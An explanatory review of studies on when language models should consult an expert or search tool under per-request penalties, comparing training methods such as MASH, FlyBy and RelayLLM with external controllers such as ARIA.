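The rule is simple arithmetic, but language models follow it badly when the penalty for asking is only stated in the prompt. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt stated an expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting it, in 54 combinations. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

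All seven models asked more often about questions they were less sure of, but they took little account of the expert's stated accuracy. When help was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the price rule implied that the request rate should rise by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In four models, introducing a small price increased the request rate by 12 points or more.

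Part of the difficulty is combining the numbers. In a separate test without questions to answer, the models almost always identified the larger of two numbers. But when given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price of asking, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. This rose to at least 83.4% when You and colleagues supplied the expected score for each action. They had switched off the models' reasoning mode, which probably made the arithmetic harder, but the problem extends beyond these seven models. In a wider test of 46 models, including some of OpenAI's GPT-6 family, 16 asked clearly more than half the time at the price that guaranteed a loss.

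Fine-tuning reduced the average loss from bad choices by 59% to 87% in three of the models on new questions with prices in the range used for training. The models also became less consistent, more often making different choices in situations where the expert's answer had the same expected value. At waiting costs above the training range, two of the three still improved and one got worse.

### Charging for searches during training

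A trainer can also penalise requests through the reward without stating the penalty in the prompt. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B, which answered factual questions and could search Wikipedia up to five times per question. The reward for a correct answer shrank with each unnecessary search, and a wrong answer received no reward.

The method compares the sixteen attempts at each question to judge how many searches were unnecessary. One version of the penalty multiplies the reward by d^(m − n), where d is the discount, m is the number of searches in the attempt, and n is the smallest number in any correct attempt. For example, a question about the birthplace of a film's director may take two searches, one for the director and one for the birthplace. If no attempt succeeds with fewer, a correct attempt with two searches earns the full reward. If the penalty applied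 to every search, a discount of 0.8 would reduce that reward to 0.64 even though both searches were needed.

Gul and colleagues tried three penalties. The most lenient, from an earlier method called OTC, still leaves a reward of about 0.90 after one unnecessary search. The exponential penalty, d^(m − n), uses a discount d of 0.5 for Natural Questions, a collection of mostly one-step questions, and 0.8 for two multi-step collections. The strictest penalty gives no reward to an attempt that used search if any attempt at the same question succeeded without it.

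### A threshold that depends on the other attempts

Gul and colleagues prove a version of the simple rule, in which the best policy answers alone when its unaided accuracy is higher than the best average reward it could get by searching. They assume that the reward for an attempt depends only on that attempt. In training, the reward for searching also depends on whether another attempt has succeeded without searching.

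Suppose k attempts in the group don't search, and the rest search once. The discount applies only if at least one of the k is correct, so the average reward for searching is

q · [d + (1 − d)(1 − p)^k].

With d = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the cut-off is still about 48% if eight attempts are unaided, because at least one of them will almost certainly be right. It rises to 54% if only one is unaided. Under the strict penalty (d = 0), the cut-off is about 16% with eight unaided attempts and 38% with one. So the more often the model already searches, the more accurate it has to be on a question before answering alone is the better choice.

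These figures are average rewards, and GRPO's normalisation changes how much they matter. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that the whole group shares. The exponential penalty d^(m − n) differs from the ordinary d^m only by such a factor, so the two produce the same update with this normalisation. Comparing an attempt with the others therefore matters most for the strict penalty, which can remove the whole reward from an attempt that searches.

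### Always searching or never searching

With the lenient penalty, the model searched exactly once for nearly every question in Natural Questions. Some harsher penalties suppressed searching. Without any preparation, the model trained with the strict penalty stopped searching altogether on both multi-step collections, and its accuracy on one of them, HotPotQA, was 27%. This probably happened because an untrained model searches poorly at first, so its early searches earn less reward than unaided guesses.

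Gul and colleagues prevented this with a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RL. A larger model answered 1,000 questions from each collection using zero, one or two searches, chosen at random, and the learner trained on the results. About 35% of these answers were wrong, and the number of searches was unrelated to the learner's knowledge. The examples only made the learner try different numbers of searches, so that RL could reinforce the number that earned the most reward.

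The table compares the main versions. "OTC" uses the lenient penalty without the warm start.

| Training | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotPotQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without search | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 |
| RL with free searches | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 |
| OTC | 58.9% | 1.00 | 44.8% | 0.81 |
| MASH, lenient penalty | 59.8% | 1.00 | 55.4% | 1.14 |
| MASH, strict penalty | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 |

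On HotPotQA, the warm start alone raised accuracy by more than 10 points with the lenient penalty, because the model learned to search twice when it needed to. On Natural Questions, the harsher penalty was the main factor. The model trained with it needed no warm start, and without one it made even fewer searches (0.49) at 52.4% accuracy.

The strict version averages 0.64 searches per question and reaches 56.4% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one search per question. It gives up 2.5 points of accuracy to save 0.36 searches, or about 7 points per search saved. This is worthwhile only if a search costs more than about 7% of the value of a correct answer.

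The model seems to have learned to skip searches on many of the questions it could already answer, without anyone labelling those questions. It answered 36% of the questions without searching and got 57.4% of those right, whereas a model trained without search got only 26% of the full set right. On questions where it searched once, its accuracy was 55.8%.

### A search request as an admission of ignorance

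A model penalised for each search during training will tend to search when it doubts its own answer. Gul and colleagues use this tendency to get abstention from the same training. They remove the search tool and treat any attempt to search as "I don't know".

With the strict penalty, the model declined 85% of the Natural Questions that the base model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. A second model, trained directly to abstain using labels that showed which questions it could answer, declined 85% and 13%. It separated the two groups a little better, but creating its labels took ten sampled answers per question.

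Search requests are an imperfect measure of ignorance, though, because they also depend on the helper. A model that is 90% sure of its answer should still search if searching raises accuracy to 95% and carries almost no penalty. In another experiment, the helper returned the correct answer. The model should still have answered the questions it knew, to avoid the penalty for asking, but in every run it learned within 50 steps to ask every time. Gul and colleagues think asking was such an easy strategy to find that the model stopped exploring alternatives. The strong helper in self-aware RL could lead to the same overuse if the solver chose when to call it.

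Penalizing each search can also teach a model to mark its uncertain answers. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a 9-billion-parameter model answer questions together. One copy received the question and queried the other two, one of which could search Wikipedia and the other a medical database. Each helper could answer firmly or mark its answer as a guess. The only reward was for the group's final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

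Eisenstein and colleagues' analysis of a simplified two-helper game also produces the price threshold. A helper should search when the tool would improve on its accuracy from memory by more than the charge, as long as the other helper's tool is clearly less useful for that question. A firm answer then suggests that the helper found something. After training, they tested the model alone. It searched on 10% to 48% of questions, depending on the tool and the collection, down from nearly all of them before training. On medical questions with the medical database, its score was almost unchanged (0.57 compared with 0.58). On an unfamiliar set of questions about obscure people and places, searching less with the Wikipedia tool lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.43.

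### Difficulty or expected benefit

The price threshold requires both p and q, but many systems estimate only p. Capability Self-Assessment, for example, delegates the questions the model predicts it will get wrong. This is equivalent to the price rule only if help works equally well on every task.

Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1 and each request for help deducts 0.10. The model solves task A 5% of the time alone and 10% with help, and it solves task B 50% of the time alone and 95% with help. Help adds 0.45 to the expected reward on B but only 0.05 on A, which is less than the deduction, so asking is worthwhile only on B. A rule based on difficulty would send A to the helper first.

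*Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) gives a practical reason for using difficulty anyway. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to consult a stronger model once while solving a problem. The stronger model sees only the question the small model sends, so the benefit of asking depends on how well the small model writes it. Estimating that benefit would require a model that already asks good questions, but training a model to ask good questions requires examples of when it should ask.

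Training breaks this circular dependence by measuring difficulty first. The small model attempts each training problem sixteen times without help, and in the main setting a problem counts as needing advice if at most twelve attempts succeed. The model then earns a reward for consulting on these problems and for working alone on the rest. Next, a separate copy of the model learns to write short, self-contained questions that lead to correct final answers within a limit on the advisor's reply. Finally, the original model practises with the complete system.

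Without training, small models did not ask more often as problems got harder, and consulting often made their answers worse. After training for difficulty, the small model asked on about 20% of MATH-500 problems and 85% of AIME problems. Kim and colleagues' method was generally more accurate for the same spending than methods that send whole problems to the stronger model. Their cut-off of 75% would be sensible under the price rule if advice had a low price and were nearly always sufficient, but it would waste many requests if the advisor often failed on the hardest problems.

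SWE-Protégé, which Kon, Pradeep and colleagues introduced in February 2026, trains a small software-repair model to recognise when it needs a stronger expert and to act on the expert's advice. Kim and colleagues point out that its training heavily penalises any attempt that never consults the expert. The first request therefore raises the model's reward instead of lowering it as the price rule does. This stops the model from collapsing into never asking, but it also penalises the model for working alone on tasks it could finish by itself.

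Training can measure the benefit of help directly by trying each task with and without it. *RelayLLM* (2026) includes both kinds of attempt in each GRPO group. It uses them to sort questions into those the small model can solve alone, those it can solve only with the larger model's help and those it fails either way, and rewards requests differently in each case. A rule based on difficulty would treat the last two groups alike.

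Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, make a similar distinction at points within a solution. They stop a model partway through and let it continue eight times. If at least one continuation succeeds, they call this an execution bottleneck, meaning that the model can reach the answer, but not reliably. If none succeeds, they call it a knowledge bottleneck. In the second case, prompting the model to check its work helped only a little, while giving it relevant information helped much more. Eight failed continuations don't prove that knowledge is missing, just as eight failed attempts don't prove that a task is impossible. But the large difference between the effects of the two prompts is evidence that the model sometimes needs information and not just more effort.

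They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, FlyBy-4B, to send short questions to stronger models. It first learned from examples in which asking one question had turned a failure into a success. RL then rewarded correct answers, with a deduction for the cost of the model's own reasoning and the help it received. Failed attempts earned zero whatever they cost, so the model could not increase its reward by spending less on an attempt that failed.

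When the trained model chose to ask, getting the reply raised its chance of success by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Making it think longer instead produced essentially no improvement. On 1,158 problems that the starting model rarely solved, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 42% at 2.7 times the cost.

Lee and colleagues also found that larger models generally gained more from the same hint, so the models that most need help may benefit least. So q is the chance that the learner succeeds after reading the reply, which can be much lower than the helper's own accuracy.

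For self-aware RL, even q would be the wrong measure, because a request is worth making only if the solution improves the solver's later performance. The utility score estimates neither q nor that improvement, and the trainer has to pay for an answer before finding out whether the helper could solve the puzzle.

### Taking the decision away from the model

ARIA, the controller that decides when a cheap model repairing software consults an expensive one, ignores what the cheap model thinks of its own chances. It acts at fixed moments: before each new instruction, when progress stalls and just before the work is submitted. At each moment it looks up one of 24 states, defined by

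- how far the work has got (four stages);
- whether the latest output contained an error, was clean or didn't exist;
- whether the advisor has already been consulted.

For each state, it stores the average return that followed consulting and the average that followed staying silent, and it chooses the higher. The return for a whole task is

G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, N is the number of consultations and κ is the price of each. Sowietzki and colleagues set κ to λ times the average cost of one consultation ($0.049), divided by the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity ($0.166). With λ = 0.10, κ is about 0.029. A consultation is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

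The controller learned from about 150 runs on some 50 tasks, choosing at random part of the time so that the runs would include the results of both actions. The price rule requires the expected benefit of a consultation. The controller estimates this directly, as the difference a consultation makes on average in a given state, without estimating p or q.

The table shows results on 50 other tasks, averaged over three runs. In every row but the last, the cheap model did the work and could receive advice at most four times per task.

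| Who decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no advice) | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| The model coordinating the work | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| A fixed rule (start, end and stalls) | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA, λ = 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| ARIA, λ = 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |
| Nobody (expensive model does the work) | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

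Chance used about 9% fewer consultations than ARIA, but its solve rate was 20 percentage points lower, so timing matters a great deal when the limit is four consultations. More than half of ARIA's consultations came just before submission, when the advisor could still catch a mistake. Consulting at every opportunity solved only 34% of tasks, probably because the four consultations were often used up before submission. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the same policy solved almost 55% at a cost of about $28, so good timing matters less if the budget allows more requests.

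The comparison with the coordinating model is harder to interpret. That model consulted less than once every two tasks, so its lower score may reflect too few requests more than bad timing. Its requests raised the success rate by 11.3 points, or about 28 points per consultation, compared with about 11 for ARIA. At the higher price of λ = 0.50, ARIA solved the same share of tasks as the coordinating model and cost slightly more, but Sowietzki and colleagues calculated that version from the old training runs instead of retraining it, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

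On varied tasks in a text terminal, ARIA solved 34.7%, the same as the fixed rule and slightly less than consulting at every opportunity. The three controllers trained for each benchmark often disagreed about individual states. With only 24 states, the controller can't distinguish an easy task from a hard one at the same stage if both have produced clean output.

Better timing doesn't guarantee that the cheap model will use the advice. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repairs, compared with 16% when the timing was random. Sowietzki and colleagues checked a sample by hand and confirmed that the model had received the relevant advice but then took no corrective action. No controller can solve this problem by itself. SWE-Protégé addresses it by training the small model to follow advice as well as ask for it.

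### Asking a person

An even simpler external rule can work when the helper is a person. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) built a Minecraft agent that asks an experienced player for help after more than three failures in a row. The threshold is fixed, and the agent doesn't judge its own ability. A separate language model, trained by RL on question answering, then talks to the player and turns the advice into a plan.

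On hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, success rose from 10% to 82%, and the player was busy for 6.3% of the total time. When the agent instead showed the player a log of its actions, success was 68% and each task took 310 seconds of the player's time, compared with 79 for the trained conversation. By these figures, the trained conversation used about 110 seconds of human attention per additional success, and the log used about 535. Learning how to ask saved human time here without any change to the rule for when to ask.

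When Wang and colleagues allowed only one failure before a request, the player was busy nearly 30% of the time on the pickaxe task, compared with about 10% when they allowed three. Above three, success fell sharply, apparently because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from. Unlike a failure count, an accurate forecast could detect these situations in advance.

### Should self-assessment decide?

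Sowietzki and colleagues keep self-assessment out of ARIA because language models are poor judges of their own errors. Experiments by You and colleagues partly support this view. In another test, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or take an answer from Qwen3-32B. An external program made the same choice by comparing each model's confidence with Qwen3-32B's accuracy minus the penalty for asking. With all the answers held fixed, the program's choices earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own.

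The confidence estimates contributed nothing to this gain, however. A program that used each model's average accuracy for every question did at least as well. Prices in the test ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 points, so most of the gain probably came from responding to the price correctly. The models' main weakness in this test was in applying the price, and their estimates for individual questions were too imprecise to help.

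MASH and FlyBy suggest that training can correct both weaknesses when each request reduces the model's reward. MASH's model learned which questions it could answer alone, and FlyBy's learned to ask when further thinking was useless. These results are consistent with ARIA's, because the models that ARIA left out of the decision had received no such training. Nobody has yet compared a trained self-assessment with an external controller on the same tasks and with the same penalty for each request.

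The two approaches can also be combined, with the model making the forecast and a program applying the price. Self-aware RL already works roughly this way. The generator forecasts difficulty and a formula outside the model triggers the request, but the formula uses a target rate instead of a price. To replace the target with a price, a trainer would have to estimate how much a supplied solution improves later performance, for example by withholding help at random from some of the selected tasks and comparing how well the solver then does on similar ones.
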